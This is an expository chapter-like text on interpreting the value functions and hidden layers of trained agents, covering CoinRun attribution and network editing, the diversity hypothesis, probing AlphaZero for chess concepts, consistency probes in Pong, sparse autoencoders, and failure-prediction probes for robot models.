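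To separate the two, the inspector redraws the bar at several lengths in all four stacked frames and changes nothing else. As a control, the inspector changes the same number of pixels in the same place without changing the bar's length, for example by altering its shade.

The inspector writes down the prediction before running the critic, and tests it on new frames rather than the ones used to form it. For example, the prediction might be that in at least 90 of 100 frames, the estimate falls each time the bar is shortened and changes much less in the control. If the estimate changes as much in the control, it probably doesn't depend on the bar's length.

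Redrawing the oxygen bar shows only whether the critic responds to it. To check whether the response is correct, the inspector has to change the oxygen level in the game's memory and compare the critic's new estimate with a Monte Carlo estimate of the return from that state.

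## A worked case: the value function of a CoinRun agent

CoinRun is a platform game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and must reach a coin at the right end, jumping over lava and dodging enemies and buzzsaws. In 2020, researchers trained an agent to play it and inspected its value function. They attributed the value to a hidden layer instead of the screen, worked out what the layer's features detected, and tested their labels by editing the network.

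### The agent and its value function

A program generates every level's layout at random, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few routes. The agent sees one 64 by 64 pixel colour image at a time and has no memory. Two small squares in the image's top left corner encode the agent's horizontal and vertical speed, which a single frame would not otherwise show.

The network starts with five convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in the image. Each filter produces a channel, which is a grid of activations that are high wherever the filter's pattern appears. Three ordinary layers follow, and the last one outputs the value and a score for each of nine actions. The team trained the network with PPO for about 2 billion steps. They had shortened a standard design from 12 convolutional layers to five. This made the network easier to inspect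 because most of the object-detecting features ended up in the third layer.

The only reward is a fixed bonus for collecting the coin. If the bonus counts as 1, then with the team's discount of 0.999 the value is

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,0.999^{T} \times \text{success}\,]$$

where $T$ is the number of steps until the agent reaches the coin, and success is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The value is therefore roughly the chance of finishing the level, reduced for delay. An agent that is certain to reach the coin in 50 steps has a value of 0.95. The trained agent failed fewer than 1% of levels, so a value of 0.95 usually meant that the coin was some way off, and not that the agent had a 5% chance of dying.

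### Dividing the value among hidden features

The team applied integrated gradients to the activations of the third convolutional layer. If $A(x)$ is that layer's activations on image $x$, and $F$ is the rest of the network, then $V(x) = F(A(x))$. The baseline set every activation in the layer to 0, so the attributions add up to $F(A(x)) - F(0)$. The program averaged the gradient at ten points along the line from the baseline to $A(x)$.

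This gives one number for each of the layer's 32 channels at every position in the image, which is too much to read. To reduce it, the team used non-negative matrix factorisation. The method takes a table $X$ without negative entries and approximates it as the product of two smaller tables, also without negative entries:

$$X \approx WH$$

Here $X$ has one row for each position in each of several thousand game frames, and one column for each channel. Each row of $H$ is a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of channels. $W$ lists how much of each direction is present at each position.

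In a made-up example with three channels, the two directions $A = (2, 1, 0)$ and $B = (0, 0, 3)$ reproduce the whole table:

| What is at the position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Amount of A | Amount of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Half-hidden coin | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Box | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Half-hidden coin by a box | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The method can only add directions together, so it can't build one object out of large contributions that cancel. As a result, its directions often match separate parts of the scene. But attributions can be negative, so the team put their positive and negative parts in separate rows and removed the minus signs.

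They also tried factorising the activations themselves, but many of the resulting directions detected walls and the ends of platforms. Factorising attributions gave more useful directions because an attribution is large only where a channel both responds and affects the value. The four directions found this way detected buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and a mixture of the agent and enemies moving right. Each direction consisted mostly of one channel, so in this layer an inspector could have learned nearly as much by looking at the right channels one at a time.

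### Labelling the directions

The factorisation produces directions without labels. To label each direction, the team found the positions in the sampled frames where it was most active and cut out the image patch at each position. They labelled a direction "coin" if nearly all of its patches showed coins.

Some directions detected different things in different parts of the screen. The coin direction also responded to the speed squares in the top left corner when the agent was running right at full speed. The two uses don't interfere, because the squares never move and coins never appear in the left half of the screen. The team made a second display to find such cases, which showed the frame that most activated a direction at each position.

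Labelling a direction from the examples that activate it most strongly can also make the label too narrow. For one direction, every example patch contained a buzzsaw, but during play the direction often responded to platforms without one. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, measured a similar problem in networks that classify photographs. They showed people images that activated a channel or neuron strongly and others that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new images activated it more. People were right about 80% of the time when the new images were extreme cases, compared with 50% for guessing, but their accuracy fell sharply on less extreme images.

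The usual alternative to searching for examples is gradient-based feature visualisation, which starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the activation of one neuron or channel. This produces recognisable textures and shapes on a well-known photograph classifier, but on the CoinRun network it produced only featureless clouds of colour beyond the first layer. The team tried shifting the image by different amounts between steps, penalising extreme colours, and maximising whole directions instead of single channels. They also retrained the agent on randomly drawn objects and on noisy images. None of these changes made a noticeable difference.

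They attribute the failure to how little visual skill CoinRun requires. The game draws its objects from a small set of pictures, so the network can recognise a buzzsaw from a few pixels in the right arrangement. That works on game screens, but most possible images are not game screens, and the network can respond to them in almost any way. Adjusting pixels to raise an activation soon produces such images. The problem probably isn't specific to CoinRun, since Such and colleagues had no more success with the value outputs of an Atari agent. *Interpretability in Action* (2024), a study of an agent that plays Minecraft, also warns that methods developed for image classifiers often fail on agents trained by reinforcement learning.

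Searching for real examples may be better even where both methods work. In all nine classifiers that Zimmermann and colleagues tested, photographs helped people predict activations more than synthetic images did.

### Replaying episodes and finding errors

The team built a viewer that replayed an episode with a coloured patch over each detected object. Separate pictures showed what raised the value and what lowered it. The attributions were easy to display because they were concentrated in a few places. In one frame, ten combinations of position and direction accounted for more than 80% of the total attribution.

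The viewer helped explain some of the agent's rare failures. In one, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent drifted right, and by the time the buzzsaw reappeared, it was too late to avoid it. In another, the platform the agent was going to land on dropped below the edge of the screen, and the agent fell short. Both failures involve the network's lack of memory, since it can't account for an object that is no longer visible. The researchers picked these cases by hand, so the cases don't show how common each cause was.

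To find errors in the value function, the team searched for time steps where the advantage estimate was unusually high or low. They used generalised advantage estimation with $\lambda = 0.95$. An extreme advantage means either that something unexpected happened or that the value estimate was wrong. They found two cases where the network responded to an object that wasn't there, which they called hallucinations:

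- The value jumped from 95% to 98% for one frame. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to be next to a wall, and the network responded to it as a coin.
- The value dropped from 94% to 85% for one frame. The agent, drawn in grey-blue, was crouching against a mottled background, and the network responded to it as a buzzsaw. There was also a real buzzsaw on the screen, but most of the drop was attributed to the agent's position.

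Neither error lasted long enough to change what the agent did. The search catches such errors because a brief false rise in value makes the advantage unusually low on the frame where it happens, and a brief false drop makes it unusually high. Suppose the value returns to 95% after the first jump. The temporal-difference error at the jump is $0.999 \times 0.95 - 0.98 = -0.031$, as if the agent had just made a mistake. The temporal-difference error one frame earlier is $+0.029$, but the advantage estimate there also includes 0.949 times the next temporal-difference error, and the two almost cancel. The search would miss a lasting error in the value, because the error almost cancels when one step's value is subtracted from the next.

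The attributions were hardest to interpret in frames that the network misread. When it misidentified the agent as a buzzsaw, most directions had both large positive and large negative attributions. Often, a large share of the attribution in such frames also fell outside the directions found by the factorisation. The team had no good explanation, though they note that unusual frames have little influence on the factorisation because it weights all frames equally. An inspector could check each explanation of a misreading by painting over the suspicious shape and running the network on the frame again.

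### Attributions with the wrong sign

Coins usually raised the value and enemies usually lowered it. In one frame, however, the buzzsaw direction had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right next to it. The team's best guess at the cause is collinearity, which means that two features nearly always appear together, so training can't determine how much each should count.

Their example is the end of a level, which always has both a coin and a long wall. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or 3 for the coin and −1 for the wall. Both give the right total on every training level, so the training error is the same. An inspector who saw the second version might wrongly conclude that long walls make the agent less likely to succeed.

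The attribution is correct, since the network does subtract 1 for the wall. But the −1 doesn't show whether walls are dangerous in the game. For the same reason, a positive attribution to the coin doesn't show that the value would follow the coin if it were moved. Testing that requires levels where the coin isn't at the end. On such levels, agents trained with the coin always at the end mostly run past the coin, a result that *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates.

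### Testing the labels by editing the network

If a direction really detects buzzsaws, removing it should make the agent run into them. The team removed a direction $v$ by changing the weights of the next layer so that they ignored it. The effect on the activations $a$ at each position is

$$a \;\to\; a - \frac{v \cdot a}{v \cdot v}\, v$$

In the three-channel example, let $v = (2, 1, 0)$ be the coin direction and take a position with activations $a = (4, 2, 3)$. Then $v \cdot a = 10$ and $v \cdot v = 5$, so the edit subtracts $2v = (4, 2, 0)$, which removes the coin component and leaves the box component, $(0, 0, 3)$.

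The researchers made one edited network without the buzzsaw direction and another without the direction for enemies moving left. Each version played 10,000 levels. For comparison, the original agent also played the game with invisible buzzsaws. The table shows the percentage of levels that each agent failed, by cause.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
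|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw direction made deaths from buzzsaws 34 times as common and barely changed deaths from other causes. The second edit also raised deaths from enemies moving right, from 0.12% to 0.97%. Enemies can turn around, so an agent that didn't react to one approaching from the right may have hit it after it turned.

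The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. It raised deaths from buzzsaws by about 12 percentage points, whereas making the buzzsaws invisible raised them by 32. Repeating the procedure to remove more directions got the agent at most about halfway to full blindness before its other abilities suffered. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the viewer did not show.

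The test is also less direct for the value function than for the agent's behaviour, because the agent acts on its action scores and doesn't use the value during play. Both outputs depend on the edited layer, so the extra deaths confirm that the direction carries information about buzzsaws and that the policy uses it, but not that buzzsaws lower the value by as much as the attributions indicate. Comparing the values of the same frames before and after the edit could test that.

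### Changing the game instead of the network

More recently, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) tested a value function directly in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*. They studied a PPO agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft with randomly generated maps. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting iron. The network receives a list of what is at each place instead of an image, so the researchers could precisely add or remove a single object and record how the value changed.

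In Crafter, an agent can collect a diamond only with an iron pickaxe. A critic that had only linked diamonds with reward would raise its estimate whenever one was in view, even without the pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues created four versions of each state, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. They left out states where the agent had the materials to make a pickaxe on the spot. The critic gave the version with both the highest value in 95.61% of cases, compared with 25% for a random ranking. In the same test for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.67%. The critic also gave a ripe plant, which the agent can eat for a reward, a higher value than an unripe one in 99.31% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

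These changes also revealed that the value estimates fell as the agent collected more tools and materials, an effect that looking for objects on the map would miss. Each achievement gives a reward only once and the agent has no memory, so its inventory is the best available record of which rewards it has already received. When Naderi and colleagues swapped inventories between early and late states of the same game, the late inventory lowered the value of both states in 89.1% of cases.

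Such a test doesn't need hidden features or labels, but it can only confirm or reject rules that someone has thought of. It also doesn't measure the size of the change, so a critic would pass even if it added only 0.01 for a collectable diamond worth up to 1. And an engineer can't use a confirmed rule to find which weights to edit, as they can with the CoinRun directions.

### The diversity hypothesis

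The CoinRun team found the third convolutional layer much easier to read than the others. Earlier layers seemed to store memorised arrangements of colours, and later layers mixed several objects in ways that were hard to interpret. They noticed that the third layer represents objects and their positions, which is also what the game randomises. The game draws its object images from a small fixed set, and its rules never change.

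They therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, which says that a network tends to learn interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, its training data vary enough at that level. They reason that a person can recognise a feature only if it is fairly general, and that training doesn't favour general features when memorising works just as well. They don't expect variety to be sufficient in every case, because a feature must also be useful for the task.

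To test the idea, they trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 different levels, with two agents for each number of levels. Two researchers then rated eight features of each agent. A feature scored well if it kept detecting the same kind of object and if its effect on the value made sense. For each number of levels, the table shows the two agents' average success on new levels and the average of the four ratings.

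| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Range of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels, so nobody could have told them apart by their training scores. The value function of an agent trained on 100 levels rose smoothly through each episode, as if the network had memorised how many steps were left. The network's features responded to background objects that have no effect on the game.

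The researchers call the hypothesis highly unproven and admit several flaws in the experiment. The ratings were subjective, and one agent trained on 100 levels received ratings of 52.5% and 8.75%. The researchers did not see the number of training levels when rating, but they could guess it from how smoothly the value rose. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which may have exaggerated it.

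The scoring rule may also have produced part of the result. A feature that reliably detected one kind of background cloud would be easy to describe, but it would score lower because clouds shouldn't affect the value. Agents that memorise levels rely on such features and also do badly on new levels. The ratings therefore partly measure whether the network uses the right objects, not only whether a person can tell what it uses. Even so, interpretability and performance on new levels did not always rise together. Agents trained on 3,000 levels completed 90% of new ones, although only about a third of their features were rated interpretable.

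### Later evidence on diversity

Zimmermann and colleagues compared image networks trained on about 1 million photographs with similar ones pre-trained on 400 million. In more than 130,000 responses, they found no practical difference in how well people could predict the activations of single channels or neurons. This counts against the idea that more data always helps. But even the smaller set is varied, and the CoinRun ratings also plateaued once there were enough levels.

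A result from another game is harder to fit with the hypothesis. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes an agent with nearly the same network as the CoinRun agent, trained on an unlimited supply of random mazes. The agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in order, and then a gem. The later convolutional layers used the same channels for all four objects and distinguished them by the strength of the activation, although one might expect such varied training to produce a separate channel for each. When the author swapped the object at the end of a path, a channel's average activation followed almost the same curve over the episode, but at a different level, with an average correlation of 0.93 to 0.96. Sparse autoencoders did not separate the objects either.

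The CoinRun edit would not work on such a layer, because removing a shared direction would affect every object at once. Changing the strength of the activations did work. The agent normally went for the blue key first 93% of the time, but when the author added 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer, it went for the green key 94% of the time. The thesis suggests that an object can be clearly represented in a layer without having a direction of its own. It doesn't refute the hypothesis, since the first layer did contain channels that each detected one object, and the author did not set out to test the hypothesis.

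Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, offer a possible mechanism for the link between variety and readable features. They trained networks with two hidden neurons to compress and reconstruct artificial data made from 10,000 rare features. With few training examples, a network gave each example its own direction, and the directions formed a regular polygon. With many examples, it gave directions to five of the underlying features and mostly ignored the rest. At intermediate numbers of examples, the arrangement was messy and the error on new data was highest. In a follow-up experiment, networks switched to general features once each feature had appeared in about ten examples.

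The networks trained on few examples looked chaotic when the researchers plotted the features, but orderly when they plotted the training examples. If larger networks behave the same way, the agents trained on 100 CoinRun levels may have had readable features. The raters were looking for kinds of object, such as coins and enemies, but might have needed to look for particular places in particular levels instead.

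## Probing hidden layers for concepts and for value itself

The CoinRun researchers found hidden features first and then worked out what they detected. With a probe, the inspector instead starts with a concept, such as whether a Seaquest submarine has a diver on board, and tests whether it can be read from a hidden layer. The concept can also be value itself, so the inspector can look for value estimates in a network that has no value output.

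### Training and scoring a linear probe

A linear probe is a weighted sum of a layer's activations:

$$\hat{c}(s) = \mathbf{p} \cdot \phi(s) + b$$

The inspector freezes the network, runs it on many states, saves the activations $\phi(s)$ and labels each state with the correct value of the concept. Training adjusts only $\mathbf{p}$ and $b$ to fit the sum $\mathbf{p}^\top \phi(s) + b$ to the labels. For a yes-or-no concept, an S-shaped function turns the sum into a probability.

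Researchers score a probe on states not used to train it. For numerical concepts, the score is usually $r^2$, which resembles explained variance but is also lowered when predictions are off by a constant. For yes-or-no concepts, it is accuracy, sometimes rescaled so that guessing scores 0.

The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one could compute the concept on its own. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property computable from the network's input. Such a probe might count the divers from a scrambled copy of the screen, so its success would not be evidence of what the agent had learned.

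### Controls for a probe

A linear probe can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Random weights produce thousands of different combinations of the inputs, and some concepts are easy to read from those. The first control is to train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. If the probe scores 0.80 on the trained network and 0.75 on the untrained one, training did little to make the concept readable.

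A second control keeps the network and replaces the labels with random ones. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels between sequences in a task of judging whether a count is odd or even. The control probes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, while the real probes reached almost 100%. This rules out a fault such as test data leaking into the training data. But no probe can predict labels that are random for every example, so even a powerful probe would pass this control.

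*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) made the control harder to pass. It gave each word one random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared, so a probe could memorise the labels and still score well on new sentences. In Pong, one could give each position of the ball a random label in the same way. The probe's selectivity is then

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the concept} - \text{accuracy on the control}$$

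A probe that scores 95% on the concept and 90% on the control may be relying on memorisation. In the 2019 paper, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy. However, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes ran on an untrained network. Control accuracy therefore depends on the layer as well as the probe, so low selectivity isn't always caused by the probe.

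A failed probe is weak evidence that the concept is missing. The layer may encode it in a way that a weighted sum can't recover, or another layer may contain it.

### Readable information that the value ignores

Suppose a Seaquest critic's last layer has two neurons, with value weights of 1 and −1. A diver on board raises both activations by 1, while a nearby enemy raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. A probe with weights of ½ and ½ gives 1 for the diver and 0 for the enemy, so it detects the diver perfectly. But the diver leaves the value unchanged ($1 - 1 = 0$), while the enemy raises it by $1 + 1 = 2$.

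Something similar may explain why the last layer of the DQN agent in *Graying the black box* encoded information about divers that did not affect the agent's value estimates. A layer may keep such information because it is useful for another output, or because nothing in training removed it.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest probing study of a value network. AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so it must have learned any human concepts in its network from the game itself. The network has 20 blocks of layers, each ending in 16,384 activations. It outputs a probability for each move and a value from −1 (loss) to 1 (win).

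Some of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose hand-written evaluation has separate terms for things like king safety and threats. The team added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. They took positions from 100,000 human games, trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions, and tested it on 30,000 others. They repeated this for every block and for many saved copies of the network, then mapped the scores for each concept. The maps include the untrained network and the raw input as controls.

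Many concepts were hard to read from either control but became readable from the network at around 32,000 of the million training steps. From then on, the scores usually rose over the first ten blocks and levelled off. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), a longer preprint of the study, reports an $r^2$ above 0.75 for Stockfish's total score from the tenth block onward, after 64,000 steps. Some concepts stayed unreadable, particularly those about pawns. The team suggests that this was partly because the penalty on the probe's weights let it use only a few activations, while a board usually has more pawns than other pieces.

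The scores for threats and for differences in material (the pieces each side has left) peaked in an early block and then dropped sharply. The network may use this information for a later calculation and then discard it, or encode it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Someone who inspected only the last layer, as in the t-SNE maps of DQN, would miss this information.

In the 12 positions where the probe most overrated White compared with Stockfish, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to account for an unfinished exchange, because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway, so it would help if its network predicted how the exchange will end.

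McGrath and colleagues caution that a probe may be detecting something that usually accompanies the concept instead of the concept itself. It is difficult to test for this by changing the board because chess concepts are entangled. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from check, removing the queen to eliminate the threat of its capture would also put the king in check.

### Recovering the value of the pieces

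To connect the concepts to the value output, McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's value from the difference in the number of each type of piece:

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(w_P d_P + w_N d_N + w_B d_B + w_R d_R + w_Q d_Q + b)$$

Here $d_R$ is the player's number of rooks minus the opponent's, and the other differences are defined the same way for pawns, knights, bishops and queens. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, the same range as the network's output. The fit uses no hidden activations, so it describes the network's output but not how the network computes it.

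Chess books usually count a knight or bishop as 3 pawns, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. If the pawn weight were 0.1, a knight or bishop would have a weight of 0.3, a rook 0.5 and a queen 0.9. A player one rook ahead would then have a predicted value of $\tanh(0.5) = 0.46$, and a player one queen ahead would have 0.72. When the team divided the fitted weights by the pawn weight, the results approached the conventional ratios after about 128,000 training steps.

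They then fitted the value to six of Stockfish's broader terms. Material and space had weights distinguishable from zero after 2,000 steps. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility became distinguishable after 8,000 steps, but grew substantially only from 32,000. A term for the balance between different types of piece ended with a weight near zero. This term was readable from early blocks but not from the last one, as one would expect if the value didn't use it directly.

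The network's play changed in a similar order. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, studied games between copies saved during training before he saw these results. He judged that the copy from step 16,000 evaluated material only crudely. That copy lost all 100 games to the copy from step 32,000. He saw king safety as the main difference between the copies from steps 32,000 and 64,000.

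The fitted weights are still correlations. A player who is a rook ahead in a human game often has other advantages as well, so the rook's weight partly reflects those advantages. Measuring the rook's own effect would require removing it from the board and seeing how the value changed, as Naderi and colleagues did with objects in Crafter.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes can find only concepts that someone has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that chess players didn't have. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. For each comparison, they computed a direction in a hidden layer. The direction had to use as few neurons as possible and score the chosen line at least as high as the rejected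 ones at every step. It represents something the chosen line increases. They also looked for directions that represent something the chosen line keeps low, such as a danger it avoids.

Most of these directions were useless, so the team applied two filters. The first tested teachability. The team took an early copy of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions with the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. They kept a direction only if the copy learned more from these positions than from random AlphaZero positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept only directions that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human ones. It removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

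Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
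| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. Because of that weakness, White could later give up a queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position.

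The grandmasters may have improved because the new puzzles were easier or because they had learned to look for strange moves, rather than because they had learned the concepts. No grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions for comparison, although the early copy of AlphaZero was trained on them. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. The directions also came without names, so the researchers tried to describe them themselves. Because the directions distinguish better plans from worse ones, they could affect AlphaZero's choice of moves without being part of its value estimate.

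### Looking for value without labels in Pong

An inspector who has no value labels can instead look for a quantity that behaves as value should. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues tried this on PPO agents that played Pong against each other. One player's gain in Pong is the other's loss. If a state is worth 0.6 to one player, the same state from the opponent's side should be worth −0.6. The team recorded each moment from both sides, as $s$ and $s'$, and trained a probe $f$ with outputs between −1 and 1 to minimise

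$$L = \big(f(s) + f(s')\big)^2 + \alpha\Big[\big(1 - |f(s)|\big)^2 + \big(1 - |f(s')|\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term is the consistency loss, which is 0 when the two outputs sum to 0. A probe that always output 0 would also achieve this, so the second term rewards outputs near 1 or −1. The approach adapts contrast-consistent search, which looks for what a language model treats as true by comparing a statement with its negation.

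The probe had some success in late layers of the critic with certain versions of the second term. In early layers and in the policy network, it mostly detected which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Changing $\alpha$ didn't help much.

The loss helps explain this, because the side the ball is on also flips when the players swap views. A probe that outputs 1 when the ball is on the player's own side and −1 otherwise has a loss of exactly 0. A correct value of 0.2 for one player and −0.2 for the other has a loss of $\alpha(0.64 + 0.64) = 1.28\alpha$. So whenever the game is close, a probe that tracks the ball's side has a lower loss than one that outputs an accurate value. The agents' own critic added to the problem, because its estimates stayed near even until the ball had passed a player.

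Supervised probes, trained to predict the critic's output, did find value in the policy network. But Dumas and colleagues judged all their probes by eye, without scoring them against the critic or the actual returns. Value in Pong also depends on only a few positions and speeds, so a probe might be able to reconstruct it from a layer that represents only those. Running the supervised probe on an untrained policy network would help show whether the trained network represents value itself or only the quantities needed to compute it.

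### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder also finds directions without labels, but it looks for many at once. It approximates a layer's activations as a sum of learned directions $\mathbf{d}_j$:

$$\phi(s) \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_j z_j(s)\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

An encoder computes the amounts $z_j$, which can't be negative and are nearly all zero in any one state. There are usually more directions than neurons. In the standard version, training minimises

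$$\Big\lVert \phi(s) - \mathbf{b} - \sum_j z_j(s)\,\mathbf{d}_j \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j(s)$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises activity. In the earlier example of superposition, an enemy set two neurons to (1, 0), low oxygen to (0, 1) and a diver to (0.7, 0.7). An autoencoder with directions for only the enemy and low oxygen would need 0.7 of each to represent a diver, a total activity of 1.4. Adding a third direction of length 1, halfway between those two, reduces the total to 0.99, so training favours it.

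If the value is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, each feature contributes $z_j\,(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{d}_j)$. With the value weights of 2 and −1 from that example, the diver now has one row in the table, with a contribution of 0.7. Previously, this contribution was split into +1.4 and −0.7 in rows for other things.

In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the method on an agent whose task they fully understood. The agent has to put shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules and learns only whether each move is accepted. It usually tries one rule and switches after a rejection. One feature was active when the agent began by putting a circle in bucket 1. That move is right under only one of the rules, and it succeeded about half the time.

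Features that were at least 80% precise for a shape or bucket covered 89% of the decisions that involved it. But when any of the features selected for a bucket was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51% of the time, because the features' false positives added up. The autoencoder was also trained to predict the agent's actions, which made it more likely to learn features for actions.

### Reading failure and progress from robot models

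Vision-language-action models control robots from camera images and written instructions. Many have no critic, but researchers have tried to use their hidden layers to predict the chance of success, which is a kind of value estimate.

*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* analysed 500 attempts, about half of them successful, by the robot model OpenVLA at ten simulated tasks. A linear classifier predicted the outcome from a sparse autoencoder's features, averaged over 40 steps. Its AUC over all held-out frames was 0.81, compared with 0.80 when it used the raw activations, so the features kept most of the relevant information.

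A warning is useful only if the robot can still recover. The researchers restored saved states and ran the policy repeatedly from each one to estimate the chance of success, as in a Monte Carlo reference. They defined the point of no return as the moment after which this estimate stayed at 10% or less. Before that point, the AUC was 0.71 with the features and 0.65 with the raw activations, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely.

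| Alarm threshold | False alarms in successful attempts | Failures caught in time | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

Part of the score could come from recognising the task. OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of attempts at one task and 12% at another, so a classifier given only the task would still beat chance, as would a language-model critic given only the difficulty of the question. One feature is harder to explain by task recognition. Of the 30 attempts that activated it most, 29 failed, and they came from four different tasks. The feature was active when the robot stopped moving near the object it was supposed to pick up.

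*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* adds a test of whether the policy uses a feature. It first names features from a fixed list of concepts, keeping a name only if it still fits on new episodes. It then holds one feature at a high value while the robot acts. For 12 of 14 types of movement, the share of steps in the named direction rose from 0–25% to 92–100%. Random features of the same strength didn't steer the arm.

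The same paper disputes an earlier finding by Swann and colleagues that most features in such models are memorised, meaning they respond only to a few episodes or scenes. In the earlier study, at most one feature in ten was general. The newer paper attributes this to the method, which averaged all the activations for a frame before training the autoencoder. The newer paper's named features detected failures in the model π0.5 with an AUC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for the raw activations, and gave half as many false alarms. The 0.71 for OpenVLA covers only the time before the point of no return, so it is not directly comparable with the π0.5 result.

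In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on π0.5's activations, using only successful attempts. At each moment, the probe predicts the fraction of the attempt's time remaining, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. This is close to a value function that counts the steps left.

During a new attempt, the monitor compares the probe's estimate of the fraction remaining with the fraction expected from the number of steps taken. If successful attempts take 100 steps on average, the fraction remaining at step 60 should be 0.4. An estimate of 0.7 means the robot is behind by 0.3, and a large enough gap sets off the alarm. The monitor's AUC was 0.788 on simulated tasks and 0.78 on real ones. It needs little extra computation because the robot model has already produced the activations. But it treats a slow attempt like a failing one, so it can raise an alarm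 when the robot would have finished late.

### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the features that produced them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types of autoencoder in the study explained 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

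Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the team compared ordinary autoencoders with restricted ones. In some, the directions stayed at or near random values. In others, the encoder's weights were random, which largely determined in advance when each feature would be active.

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions predict when features are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
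| Reading concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A feature with a convincing description may therefore depend little on what the autoencoder learned. Researchers inspecting a value network could run the same comparison by training a second autoencoder with nearly random directions and checking whether its features look equally meaningful.

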